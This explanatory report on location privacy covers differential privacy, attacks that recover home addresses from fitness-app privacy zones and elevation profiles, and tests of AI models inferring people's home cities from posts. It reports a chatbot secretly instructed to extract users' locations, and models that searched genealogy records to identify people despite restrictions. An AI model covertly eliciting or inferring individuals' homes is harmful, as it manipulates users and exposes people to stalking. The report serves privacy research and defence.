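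According to Kazan and colleagues, the condition that limits the ratio also limits the absolute change in the intruder's belief, whatever he believed at the start. His belief can move by at most 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and about 24 points at ε = 1. This is their reply to some critics, who object that limiting a ratio misses what people care about, because doubling a risk of one in a million is harmless but a small increase in a risk that is already high may not be.

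Neither limit applies to population inference. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that privacy loss should be judged by comparing what an observer concludes from the real release with what the observer would have concluded if it had left out one person's data. Comparing the observer's beliefs before and after the release would count the smoking study as a privacy violation, because the study changes what an insurer believes about every smoker.

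Suppose a company publishes a differentially private table of how often people in each London borough complain about trains, praise particular markets or use certain expressions. An intruder compares the table with Hazel's public posts and concludes that she lives in Lewisham. The company has still met its privacy guarantee, because the table would have been almost identical without her data. Differential privacy limits only what the company's release reveals about her data, and the intruder inferred her borough by combining other people's data with her own posts.

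### Blurring one person's position

Differential privacy works for a custodian who publishes figures about many people, but not for someone who wants her phone to find nearby restaurants. Her position is then the entire data set, and an answer that hardly depended on it would be useless to her.

Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, adapt the idea to this case. The phone sends a randomly blurred position, and the protection depends on distance. A procedure K is ε-geo-indistinguishable if, for all pairs of true positions x and x′ and every set Z of possible reports,

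Pr[K(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(ε d(x, x′)) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ Z],

where d(x, x′) is the straight-line distance between the two positions. Nearby positions must produce similar reports, while distant ones may produce very different reports. Here ε is a rate per unit of distance, so its value depends on whether the user measures in metres or kilometres.

Suppose Hazel chooses ε = 0.69 per kilometre, which makes e^ε equal to 2. A report can then be at most twice as likely from her flat as from a house one kilometre away. An intruder who initially thought the two equally likely could become at most 67% sure that she was at her flat. The report can be up to 32 times as likely from her flat as from a place five kilometres away, and up to about a million times as likely as from one 20 kilometres away. The restaurant service can tell that she is in London but learns little about which street she is on.

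To achieve this, the phone draws a random point around the true position x, with a probability density at each point z of

(ε²/2π) × e^(−ε d(x, z)).

The mechanism picks a direction at random and then a distance, which averages 2/ε. For Hazel, that average is 2.9 kilometres, and about one report in twenty lands more than 6.8 kilometres away. Real devices round coordinates to a grid, which slightly weakens the guarantee, so Andrés and colleagues adjust the noise to compensate. *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020) develops the approach for road networks, where straight-line distance can be a poor measure of how far apart two places are.

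Repeated reports are a more serious problem. If the phone blurs n positions separately, the guarantee for the whole set weakens from ε to nε. After ten reports from Hazel's flat, the limit for a house a kilometre away rises from a factor of 2 to 1,024. An intruder who averaged a hundred reports would typically miss the flat by only about 300 metres. A phone could avoid this by blurring the flat's position once and reusing the result, but a run is harder to protect because its points are all different and closely related.

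An intruder can learn more from even a single location report by combining it with what they already know. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an intruder who knows that a user is at an airport but not which one. Any report accurate enough to find a nearby restaurant reveals the city, and the city usually reveals the airport.

### Adding up clues about a city

No noise has been added to Hazel's posts to protect them, and ordinary remarks can reveal which city someone lives in. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and 5% of them belong to Londoners. An intruder who knows nothing about an account's author should start with a 5% probability that she lives in London. This starting probability is called the prior.

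Each clue then changes this probability according to its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = Pr(clue | lives in London) / Pr(clue | lives elsewhere).

If 16% of Londoners on a platform complain about late trains, compared with 2% of everyone else, such a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of the writer being a Londoner. If a remark about having to stand all the way to work appears in 10% of London accounts and 2% of others, its ratio is 5. If a particular turn of phrase appears in 30% of London accounts and 10% of others, its ratio is 3. Differential privacy caps the same kind of ratio at e^ε, but for how much one person's data can change the probability of a given release.

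Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are 5/95, or 1 to 19. If the clues are independent among Londoners and also among people elsewhere, the intruder can multiply:

posterior odds = 1/19 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 120/19 ≈ 6.3.

This corresponds to a probability of 120/139, or about 86%. The strongest clue, the complaint about trains, would alone raise the probability only to 30%.

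The intruder still doesn't know who the author is. Of the 5,000 London accounts, 24 would be expected to contain all three clues, along with about four accounts from elsewhere. Like Hazel's colleague with the five runners, he can't use the clues to tell the owners of these accounts apart, but most of the owners live in London.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the same three ratios pointed to a town with 0.1% of the accounts, the probability would be only 11%. For a city with 40% of the accounts it would be 99%, but guessing that city for every account would already be right 40% of the time.

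The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because the first two clues both come from commuting by rail. Someone who complains about late trains is likely to complain about standing on them too, wherever she lives. Suppose that among people who make the first complaint, 45% of Londoners and 30% of others also make the second. The second clue's ratio is then 1.5, down from 5 when taken alone. The table shows how many accounts still fit as the intruder adds each clue.

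| Clue added | If independent: London / elsewhere | Chance of London | If the train clues overlap: London / elsewhere | Chance of London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 / 95,000 | 5% | 5,000 / 95,000 | 5% |
| Late trains | 800 / 1,900 | 30% | 800 / 1,900 | 30% |
| Standing to work | 80 / 38 | 68% | 360 / 570 | 39% |
| Turn of phrase | 24 / 3.8 | 86% | 108 / 57 | 65% |

The correct answer is now about 65%, and an intruder who multiplies 8, 5 and 3 gets an answer 21 percentage points too high. If the second and third clues only repeated the first, the correct answer would be 30%. Multiplying can also give too low an answer, when two details often occur together in one city and almost never elsewhere, but clues about the same habit usually overlap.

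Misreading a clue can cause an equally large error. Suppose the intruder also finds Hazel's photograph from Porto and treats it as evidence of where she lives, with a ratio of 1/20 for London. Even if he counts the three original clues as independent, his probability that she lives in London falls from 86% to 24%. If Londoners visit Porto about as often as the platform's other users, the ratio should have been close to 1, and the photograph should have barely changed his probability.

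### Five predictions

None of these works predicts how well a general-purpose model will infer people's city or street from what they share. The five predictions below are an interpretation of the theory, and experiments could contradict any of them.

1. Details combine. A model should locate people more accurately when it has more posts, photographs or points from the same person, even if no single item is revealing. The gains should shrink as later items repeat earlier ones. If a hundred varied posts worked no better than one, this prediction would be wrong.

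2. A success rate will mean little until someone compares it with the base-rate guess. A system that scores well where one city dominates the test should look worse on a sample with equal numbers from each city, and many of its errors should place people from small towns in large cities.

3. Risk depends on auxiliary information as well as on the trace. The same run or post should become more revealing when an intruder gains a height map, a search engine or personal knowledge of the author. Sharing something that seemed safe last year may therefore become risky without any change to the data.

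4. Making a trace coarser should help, but slowly, as it did with the phone records. In the worked example with independent clues, deleting the turn of phrase lowers the chance of London from 86% to 68%, and deleting the complaint about late trains instead lowers it to 44%, still almost nine times the prior. This is the least secure of the five predictions, because the phone evidence comes from traces with many points. A photograph may contain only one useful clue, and blurring that clue could remove nearly all the risk.

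5. Risk should be concentrated in people with rare details. A remark that 1 in 50 Londoners makes and 1 in 10,000 other people make has a likelihood ratio of 200, which alone raises a 5% prior to 91%. Tests should therefore find a minority of people whom models locate very precisely and many others whom they barely locate at all. The detail must be rarer elsewhere than in the right place, however. Beekeeping could help an intruder work out which Londoner Hazel is, but if it is equally common everywhere, it gives him no reason to think that she lives in London.

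## Finding the city, borough or route from fitness and movement data

Fitness apps such as Strava give people two main ways to hide the location of a workout they share. They can remove the map and leave the statistics, as Hazel did with her run, or keep the map and hide the parts of the route near home. Researchers have attacked both methods. Trained classifiers can often pick the right city from a short list using an elevation profile without a map, but they do much worse with boroughs, and the published experiments have not recovered a route. When the map shows a route with its ends hidden, researchers have often recovered the protected address to within a few doors.

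### From heights to a city

Meteriz, Yıldıran and Mohaisen (2020), in *You Can Run, But You Cannot Hide*, tested whether a shared elevation profile reveals where someone exercised. They reported the same results with Joongheon Kim in *Understanding the Potential Risks of Sharing Elevation Information on Fitness Applications*. The group then added more classifiers in a journal article, *Learning Location From Shared Elevation Profiles in Fitness Apps* (Meteriz-Yildiran, Yildiran and colleagues, 2024).

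Meteriz and colleagues also asked 60 people who use such apps outdoors whether hiding the map and sharing only statistics such as speed and elevation was enough to protect their privacy. Twenty-five answered yes, 18 maybe and 17 no. About half said they start their workouts at home and 76% said they finish there, so a recovered route would usually lead to an address. (The preprint gives 59% and almost 70% for what appears to be the same survey.) More than a third said they start from school, which suggests that many were students and that the sample is a poor guide to runners in general.

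The researchers imagined three intruders with different auxiliary information. A former contact whom the target has blocked may still have the target's old mapped workouts and wants to find where a new one took place. Someone who has learned the target's city, perhaps from a public profile, wants to know the borough. A stranger knows nothing about the target but can collect elevation data for any number of candidate cities. The researchers did not attack any real users.

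They simulated the former contact using the records of one volunteer, whose 736 activities took place around Washington, Orlando, New York and San Diego. For the other two intruders, they collected Strava segments, which are stretches of road or trail that users define to compare their times. They gathered 6,920 segments from ten places, including 2,437 from New York and 83 from Tampa, and looked up the heights along each one in Google's elevation service. Always answering "New York" would have been right for 35% of these segments, so in the main tests they drew equal numbers from each place.

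A classifier needs its input in a standard form, so one approach turned the heights into text. The researchers rounded each height down, to a whole number for the volunteer's data and to three decimal places for the segments. They then gave every distinct value its own short string of letters and wrote the strings out in order, so a climb from 12 to 15 metres might become "AC AD AE AF". Each string needs about log_l c letters, where c is the number of distinct heights and l is the number of letters in the alphabet. With a 26-letter alphabet, two letters per string are enough for 676 heights. The program then counted how often each string, and each sequence of up to eight strings, occurred in a profile, much as a spam filter counts words and phrases. This encoding ignores how close two heights are, so 12.347 and 12.348 become unrelated words.

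The other approach was to draw each profile as a line graph of 200 heights, 32 by 32 pixels in size. The vertical axis ran from the profile's lowest point to its highest, so that even gentle slopes filled the picture, and the colour of the line showed roughly how high the ground was. A convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns, classified the graphs. For the text, the researchers trained a support vector machine, which finds boundaries between classes, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a simple neural network. They usually trained on nine tenths of the profiles and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

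### What 93.9% accuracy means

In a test by Meteriz and colleagues with ten cities and 82 segments from each, a support vector machine assigned 70.2% of profiles to the right city. This figure is the average recall, where recall is the share of a city's profiles that the classifier assigned to that city. Because every city contributed the same number of profiles, average recall equals the share of all profiles placed correctly. The same table reports an accuracy of 93.9%, which must therefore measure something else.

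The likely explanation is that the researchers scored each city as a separate yes-or-no question. Take 100 profiles and ten cities, which makes 1,000 questions of the form "Is this profile from Tampa?" If the classifier places 70 profiles correctly and 30 wrongly, each misplaced profile produces two wrong answers, a "no" for its true city and a "yes" for another one. That makes 60 errors in 1,000 answers, or 94% accuracy. In general, with C classes of equal size and recall r,

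accuracy = 1 − 2(1 − r)/C.

For r = 0.702 and C = 10, the formula gives 94.0%. The researchers don't state this calculation, which is based on the published tables, but it reproduces all 15 accuracy figures in their main city test to within 0.8 percentage points. The table below shows its results for the support vector machine.

| Cities | Reported accuracy | Share placed correctly (recall) | Share placed correctly by guessing | Accuracy of guessing on the reported measure |
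|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 69.8% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 90.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% | 68.0% |
| 7 | 90.7% | 66.7% | 14.3% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 91.9% | 68.6% | 12.5% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 70.2% | 10.0% | 82.0% |

The reported accuracy is higher for ten cities than for three, although picking one city from ten is harder. The formula produces this result because every extra city adds many easy questions whose answer is "no".

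Placing 70% of profiles correctly is still a strong result, since guessing would place 10%. That accuracy would not carry over directly to a stranger's run, because people are not spread evenly over ten cities. If the classifier's errors are spread evenly, it assigns a given city to 70.2% of the profiles from there and to 3.3% of the profiles from each of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 21. If 5% of an app's users live in the predicted city and the rest live in the other nine, the prediction has a 53% chance of being right. For a town with 0.1% of the users, the chance is 2%.

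Height above sea level probably explains much of this accuracy. The share placed correctly rose from 70% to 78% when the number of cities went from three to five. Judging by the sample sizes, the two added cities were Colorado Springs and Minneapolis. Colorado Springs lies some 1,800 metres above sea level, so almost any profile from there would be easy to identify. Meteriz-Yildiran and colleagues likewise attribute their best city results to differences in the range of heights. An app could remove this clue and keep the shape of the climb by setting the starting height of every run to zero, though the researchers did not test that.

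The classes may also be narrower than their names suggest. The New York class has exactly as many segments as the Manhattan class in the borough test, so the classifier may have learned to recognise only Manhattan. The counts for Los Angeles, San Francisco and New Jersey also each match the count for a single district.

In the journal article, the best accuracy for ten cities rises to 95.36%, from a random forest that used the heights directly instead of the text. The article gives no recall for this test. If this accuracy is also the yes-or-no measure, the forest placed about 77% of profiles correctly. But the researchers seem to have mixed two measures in one table. Another type of neural network, trained on the text, scores 17% for ten cities and 20% for five. A classifier that names one of ten cities for each profile scores at least 80% on the yes-or-no measure, even if every answer is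 wrong. The low scores must therefore be shares of profiles placed correctly, and comparing them with the 95.36% would be a mistake.

### Boroughs are much harder

An intruder who already knows the city learns much less from a profile. The text results in the table below are calculated from the accuracies in the preprint, which range from 61% to 79%, assuming that those accuracies use the yes-or-no measure and that the classes are of equal size. The image results are the recall that Meteriz and colleagues report for a network they trained in stages on balanced subsets of the data.

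| Area | Districts | Guessing | Text, calculated | Image, reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 6 | 17% | 37% | 18% |
| Los Angeles | 4 | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| San Francisco | 4 | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Miami | 3 | 33% | 53% | 26% |
| New Jersey | 3 | 33% | 45% | 40% |
| Washington | 2 | 50% | 61% | 73% |

For New York, the image network's reported accuracy was 72.8%, but guessing would score 72.2%. The journal article repeats this result, with a recall of 18.15%. Even the 73% for Washington is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two "districts" is Baltimore, a separate city.

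The researchers say this is because heights within one city do not differ enough. In New York, most heights lie between 13 and 95 feet. Their newer classifiers do better there. A random forest that used the heights directly reached 84% accuracy, which would mean it placed about 53% of profiles in the correct district out of six. The researchers also report 99.54% for Miami, but that figure is hard to trust. Miami's smallest district supplied only 18 segments, so a balanced test has 54 in all, and none of the 14 other combinations of method and data exceeded 84%.

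### Repeated runs, clean heights and missing routes

The intruder who has the target's old workouts does best. In the preprint, the classifiers were 95.8% accurate when choosing among four areas and more than 98% accurate with two or three. But the four-way test used only 18 activities from each area, and the areas were hundreds of kilometres or more apart, such as Orlando and Washington. The volunteer also repeated routes. Rectangles drawn around pairs of routes in the same area overlapped by 35% on average, so the training data probably included parts of many test routes.

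That is realistic for a former contact, since people repeat their favourite runs. It is less relevant to a stranger, who has no old runs to compare. When the researchers rebuilt the segment data with a similar overlap, the highest share of segments placed correctly rose from 71% to 84% for three cities, but only from 70% to 71% for ten. They describe the original segments as free of overlap because they collected them from separate grid squares. That rules out overlap between squares, but two popular segments within one square could still cover the same hill.

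In the city and borough tests, every segment's heights came from the same digital map, but a runner's profile comes from a watch or phone that can be wrong by several metres. A stranger would have to compare noisy profiles with clean ones, and the tests did not include this comparison. Segments are also popular stretches that people choose for competition, often because they include a climb. A flat jog around the block would give a classifier much less information.

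None of these experiments recovered a route, although the preprint's subtitle includes the phrase "trajectory prediction". The classifiers could only choose from a list of places. *From Options to Action* (Ioannou, Aktypi and Athanasopoulos, 2026) nevertheless cites the work as showing that elevation profiles alone can reveal people's workout routes. Meteriz-Yildiran and colleagues do suggest how an intruder who knows the city might narrow down the route, by collecting profiles from all over the city and looking for the few that resemble the target's. This seems plausible for a long, hilly run, because few sequences of streets would rise and fall in the same way, but for a short run on flat ground the list of candidates could be enormous.

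Meteriz-Yildiran and colleagues also tried a defence, adding noise to a tenth of the volunteer's height data. In a small test with two cities, this reduced the support vector machine's accuracy from 95% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. But the noise also changes the total ascent and descent, which runners often want to show. The researchers suggest sharing only these totals, or heights rounded to tens of feet, but they did not measure how much protection this would give.

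### Routes with hidden ends

For the many people who also want to share the map, several apps offer an endpoint privacy zone, an area around a home or workplace in which the app hides the start or end of any route. An intruder can still see the rest of the route, which reveals the city and usually the neighbourhood, so the zone protects only the last few hundred metres.

For *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks* (2018), Hassan, Hussain and Bates collected almost 21 million public Strava activities from May 2016. About 432,000 of the 3 million athletes had used a privacy zone. At the time, each zone was a circle centred on the protected address, and users chose from five sizes, up to a radius of one kilometre. Every visible route stopped at the edge of the circle. A few runs in different directions therefore marked several points on the edge, and three points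 are enough to locate the centre.

The researchers first drew artificial zones around places where athletes often started or finished, and their program found the centre for 96.6% of the athletes. On the real zones, it produced a location for 84% of the athletes, and for 95.1% of those with at least three protected activities. The researchers had no true addresses to check these locations against, so the two figures measure only how often enough routes pointed to the same centre. The evidence that the centre was the right address comes from the artificial test. Larger zones were harder to break, with a success rate of about 45% at one kilometre, mainly because they hid entire runs.

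People can also infer hidden locations by eye. In *Users Can Deduce Sensitive Locations Protected by Privacy Zones*, Mink, Yuile and colleagues (2022) asked 603 participants in an online study to guess hidden locations from maps of activities. With three activities and the most common zone size, 68% of guesses fell within 50 metres of the hidden location. Participants who saw three activities were also more confident than those who saw one.

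After Hassan and colleagues disclosed the problem, the companies changed their zones. Strava began to shift the centre of each new zone at random, so that the address was inside the circle but not in the middle. Garmin Connect varied where it cut off each route. Map My Tracks, which says in *Privacy zone enhancements for added security* that the warning came on 22 February 2018, also adopted a form of shifting.

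Shifting the centre helps, but Hassan and colleagues had already found a weakness in this method. Runners often head fairly directly for home, so the visible ends of their routes tend to point towards it. The researchers extended those ends in straight lines, looked for where the lines crossed, and located between 36% and 45% of addresses to within 50 metres. A random guess inside the zone would succeed 6% of the time for the smallest zones and 0.25% for the largest. The researchers had generated the shift with the same kind of random noise that geo-indistinguishability uses. That noise hides the address from someone who sees only the circle, but the direction of the runs can still reveal it.

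### The distance that the map leaves out

*A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger gap. Most of the apps hid part of a route on the map but still counted it in the reported distance, so an outsider could calculate how far the runner had travelled out of sight. Suppose a runner's route disappears at a known corner and she covers another 310 metres. If she took the shortest way home, she lives at one of the few places 310 metres from that corner by road. Runs that enter the hidden zone elsewhere each give another set of places, and usually only a small area fits them all.

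Dhondt and colleagues tested this on 1.4 million activities from 4,000 Strava users. They too needed known addresses, so they took places where unprotected activities repeatedly started or finished and simulated shifted zones around them. The attack succeeded for 85% of zones with a radius of 200 metres, which was the smallest and most popular size. The success rate fell to 55% at a radius of one kilometre and 39% at 1.6 kilometres.

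The definition of "success" is slightly generous, because the true address only had to lie within 23 metres of any one of the predicted points, and a 200-metre zone typically had ten. But most of these points were so close together that they amounted to one place, and the typical error was about 16 metres. The sample also favoured the intruder, since only 2,527 of the 4,000 users had a place with at least 15 recorded starts or finishes. People who run from home less often would be safer.

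More runs made little difference unless they entered the zone from new directions. Hazel could leave home along the same street a hundred times and reveal little more than she did in the first few runs, because each run gives much the same clue, but one run in the opposite direction might reveal where she lives. Dense street networks protected people, especially in large zones, because more places lie at the same distance from a given corner.

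The researchers also tried several defences in simulation. Adding random noise to each reported distance left the success rate unchanged, because the errors average out over many runs. Rounding the distances worked much better, and rounding to about 500 metres stopped the attack completely, but few runners would accept such coarse distances from an app they use to measure their progress. Creating a new zone around the same address could even help an intruder, because the app would cut the old routes at new points.

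Of the six apps that Dhondt and colleagues examined, only Relive resisted the attack. It deletes the hidden section, so every protected run looks shorter than it was. Strava had by then introduced an option to hide a set distance from the start and finish of any activity, wherever it takes place, but this does not help if the app still reports the full distance. Before a talk at Black Hat Asia, a security conference, the researchers said the problem remained largely unresolved, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones*.

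Ioannou and colleagues report that any logged-in user can still see the GPS points, elevation and accumulated distance of a public Strava activity, but it is unclear whether in 2026 that distance still includes the hidden section. They found that 14.5% of users had privacy zones, about the same as in 2016. Non-users' reasons included not knowing about the feature and seeing no need for it. For most users, then, the start of a public run is visible without an attack.

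### Positions without place names

Movement data can reveal a location even when a publisher removes every name and route. Strava's global heat map combined the public activities of 27 million users to show where people exercise. Thousands of runners blended together in cities, but in some remote areas the only bright lines came from soldiers, and in January 2018 observers noticed that the map showed the locations of military bases. Although the map identified no one, readers could tell which group was behind the lines, which is also a weakness of any table with very small counts.

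Researchers can identify a location from masked coordinates in a similar way. YJMob100K is a public file of the movements of 100,000 people in an unnamed Japanese metropolitan area. It gives positions as numbered squares on a 500-metre grid and conceals the grid's location and the dates. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi recovered both in *Breaking Anonymity at Scale* (2025) by comparing the file's population density, spatial structure and daily rhythms with outside information.

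They located the whole file, which does not by itself name anyone in it. But the mask was the same for everybody, so it failed for everybody at once. An intruder who knows where the grid lies can match each person's usual night-time square to a real neighbourhood 500 metres across. The intruder can then compare the file with real sightings, which makes the high uniqueness of phone traces a more practical problem.

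An elevation profile also lacks coordinates, but it contains far less to match because it is one line from one person. The Japanese file contains the habits of 100,000 people, which together reproduce the shape of a city. Releasing more people's data can therefore make it easier to recover a hidden fact common to the whole file, such as the location of the grid, even if each person becomes slightly less distinctive.

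### What general-purpose models add

All of the attacks on fitness data above used special-purpose programs or human judgement. There appears to be no published test of whether a general-purpose model can name a place from its elevation profile. Hazel therefore cannot infer from the classifier results what would happen if someone pasted her profile into a chatbot.

An unaided model could probably infer little about location from an elevation profile, because few texts describe places by their elevation and a run between 20 and 60 metres above sea level would fit thousands of towns. Other details in a workout summary, such as the language or the name of a running club, might well reveal more.

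An agent that can write and run programs might do much better, because it could obtain elevation data and build a classifier like those of Meteriz and colleagues instead of recognising the heights itself. Dhondt and colleagues assumed an intruder who was "reasonably technically sophisticated", and an agent might give that ability to someone who lacks it. No results seem to exist for either task, so this is a prediction about the effort required. Even a perfect agent would be limited by the data, and could not tell apart two flat boroughs with the same elevation.

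Researchers have applied general-purpose models more often to lists of timed positions, though mostly for purposes other than attack. *LIMP*, a 2024 system for predicting people's movements, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the likely purpose of stops, including home and work. This would help an intruder only modestly, because the coordinates are already in the data and a simple rule, such as choosing the place where the phone spends most nights, would often find the home too. A model can be more flexible than such a rule with night workers or people who split the week between two homes. Researchers have also given agents the separate task of linking such coordinates to a name.

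A useful test on fitness data would use profiles recorded by ordinary watches and let the model name any city in the world. It would compare the model alone, an agent with elevation data and a trained classifier on the same runs, and report the share each placed correctly next to the accuracy of a base-rate guess. It should also include several runs from each person, because the published city and borough tests use one profile at a time, while someone like Hazel may share a hundred in a year.

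## Finding a home city from written posts

General-purpose models can usually work out which metropolitan area someone lives in from a week of ordinary posts. In a test Anthropic published in September 2026, the median error was 20 to 31 kilometres, depending on the model. Models came within a kilometre of home for a small minority of people, most of whom had mentioned a place such as a campus, venue or street.

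### The clues in ordinary writing

*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a research collection of posts from the discussion site Reddit, reports that only a small fraction of posts explicitly mention a location. But writers can reveal their city by mentioning a local institution, event or bus network, or by using local words.

Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, trained a program on Twitter posts with known coordinates and listed the words it associated most closely with certain cities. For Los Angeles, these included UCLA, the supermarket chain Ralphs and LAUSD, the school district. For Philadelphia, they included the transit authority SEPTA, two sports teams and "jawn", a local word that can stand for almost any noun. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) gives "hella" and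 "yinz" as other examples of regional words common on social media. The city lists also include ordinary words that few writers would think to remove. "Irked" pointed to Philadelphia and "bogus" to Chicago, presumably because people there used them more often.

Other clues depend on local knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". This is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly linked it to Melbourne. In another example, a commuter describes fare zones and a trip to Stanley Park. The researchers rated the location fairly easy to infer if the commuter also mentioned the "western capital of Canada", but hard otherwise, because a person might have to look up the park. A model may be able to place the park in Vancouver without looking it up.

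### Combining the clues in one post

Suppose Hazel expands her complaint about the train:

"My train was late for the third time since Monday, but there's no Tube round here and the only other option was two buses. We reached the museum ten minutes before closing, so my nephew never saw the overstuffed walrus."

The word "Tube" suggests London, although the post doesn't mention a town. Only six of London's 32 boroughs have no Underground station, and Lewisham is one of them. The walrus is a well-known exhibit at the Horniman Museum, which is in Lewisham.

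Suppose the 32 boroughs start out equally likely, and a Lewisham resident is ten times as likely as a resident of any other borough to mention the walrus. That clue alone raises the chance of Lewisham from 3% to 10/41, or 24%. If the remark about the Tube has already narrowed the list to six boroughs, including Lewisham, mentioning the walrus raises the chance from 17% to 10/15, or 67%.

That calculation overstates the certainty, because "round here" refers to a neighbourhood rather than a borough. Parts of Southwark close to the museum have no Tube station either, so a model that ruled out whole boroughs would discard one of the most likely alternatives. People also travel across London to visit museums. The post is strong evidence that Hazel lives in south-east London, weaker evidence that she lives in Lewisham, and almost no evidence of which street she lives on.

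### From trained classifiers to general-purpose models

Earlier programs needed many labelled examples to learn such associations. Rahimi and colleagues used GeoText, a public collection of geotagged Twitter posts written in 2010 by about 9,500 people in the United States. Their program divided the country into 32 regions, counted the words in each person's posts and learned which words indicated which region. Its median error was 380 kilometres, and it placed 40% of people within 161 kilometres (100 miles).

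Adding a record of who mentioned whom reduced the median error to about 60 kilometres, because people tend to interact with others nearby. More training data also helped. In a collection of 449,000 US users, the text-only program had a median error of 91 kilometres, although it did worse in states with few training users, such as Maine and Montana. Most of the large errors the researchers examined placed people from the eastern United States in the west, particularly in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

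Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that a general-purpose model could infer such facts without task-specific training. They labelled 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, with up to eight attributes each: location, place of birth, age, sex, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They did the labelling themselves and could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases, whereas the models saw only the comments.

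GPT-4 performed best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the label for 85.5% of all attributes and 86.2% of locations. With three guesses per attribute, it got at least one right 95.2% of the time.

GPT-4's 86% accuracy for location covers only the 232 profiles for which a labeller was at least "quite certain" of the answer. It matched the label for about 200 of these, or 38% of all 520 profiles. Nobody knows how well it would have done on the others. The researchers also chose comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal personal attributes, and some location labels gave only a state or country. The 86% therefore does not mean that GPT-4 could find the home city of 86% of Reddit users. It would also help to know how accurate a guess based only on where most Reddit users live would be, because *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* describes them as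 heavily concentrated in English-speaking countries and a few large states.

The labels are human inferences, not confirmed facts. Two labellers independently assessed about a quarter of the data, and they agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes where both were reasonably certain. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222 labels, so some of its apparent errors may have come from doubtful labels.

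The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments. They had too little access to test Claude 2 and Claude Instant, but they gave each of the other models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and compared its continuations with the originals. The close matches were well-known jokes, web addresses and other material that appears in many places online, so verbatim memorisation explains little of the result.

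Speed and cost may matter more than accuracy, since a human investigator could already do this work. Human labelling took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, whereas GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model was 240 times as fast and cost a hundredth as much. Part of the speed came from running several copies at once, which someone searching thousands of profiles could also do.

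An intruder could also ask for more clues. The researchers simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to learn where its user lived. It talked to 20 invented users, played by another copy of GPT-4 that was told not to reveal private information. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot inferred the location correctly 60% of the time. Real people might be more suspicious or more careless than the simulated users.

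### A week of posts from 1,697 people

Anthropic's test used the same GeoText collection as Rahimi and colleagues. It covered the 1,697 of 1,895 people in the test set whose posts showed a clear home location. Six models tried to locate each person's home from one week of posts. GeoText already had codes in place of usernames.

To stop the models from looking up the answer, a monitor blocked any search that contained a person's code or an exact passage from a post. The search logs contained no attempts to retrieve the collection.

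| Model | Median error | Share of people for whom it searched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km | over 99% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km | over 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.4 km | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.0 km | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km | over 99% |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km | none |

The models clearly extracted a lot of useful information from the posts. Their median error was 20 kilometres, while always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 kilometres. But an error of 20 kilometres usually leaves an intruder with dozens of possible districts, and the error was larger than that for half the people.

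The results are also far better than the 380 kilometres that Rahimi and colleagues achieved from text alone, although the two tests differ. The older test used the location of a person's first geotagged post as the right answer and did not exclude people without a clear home. These differences probably explain only a small part of the gap.

Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 are open-weights models from Chinese developers, so anyone can download and run them. Their errors were close to those of the Claude models, and Anthropic concludes that the main abilities involved are now common across models. If so, people like Hazel would get little protection if only one company blocked such requests. Searching more did not guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 ran searches for just over half of the people and still had a lower median error than Sonnet 5, which ran them for nearly everyone.

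GeoText has been public since 2010, so it may have been in the models' training data. To test this, Anthropic gave each model only the codes of 185 other people and asked where they lived. The median errors ranged from 800 to 2,000 kilometres, compared with 677 kilometres for always guessing New York, so the models had evidently not memorised which code belonged to which place. A model could still, in principle, recognise a post that appeared next to its coordinates in the training data, and this check would not detect that.

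Other features of the test make it hard to predict results for people posting today. The posts are 16 years old and come only from the continental United States. Everyone in the collection had allowed Twitter to attach coordinates to some posts, and such people may write more openly about where they are. On the other hand, the collection covers only a week, and many accounts now contain years of posts.

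Anthropic suspects that the models would do better without its restrictions, if they could search the web freely, identify people and build up a file on each person over several rounds, but it did not test this. The models often tried to identify people anyway. When one person's memorial post gave a grandmother's surname, two models searched surname or genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 kilometres from the person's home.

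### The people found within a kilometre

At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 people, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic examined how:

- 95 had given explicit clues, such as the name of a dormitory, venue or street, or a ZIP code.
- 17 had revealed their location through dialect, slang and local topics, such as transit lines, radio stations and sports teams.
- 23 were probably lucky guesses, in which a model identified the metropolitan area and named the centre of a city where the person happened to live.

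The 17 people in the middle group make up only 1% of everyone in the test. Even that share may overstate how precisely a model can locate someone from indirect clues. A sports team or radio station points to a city rather than a street, so luck probably contributed to some of these successes too.

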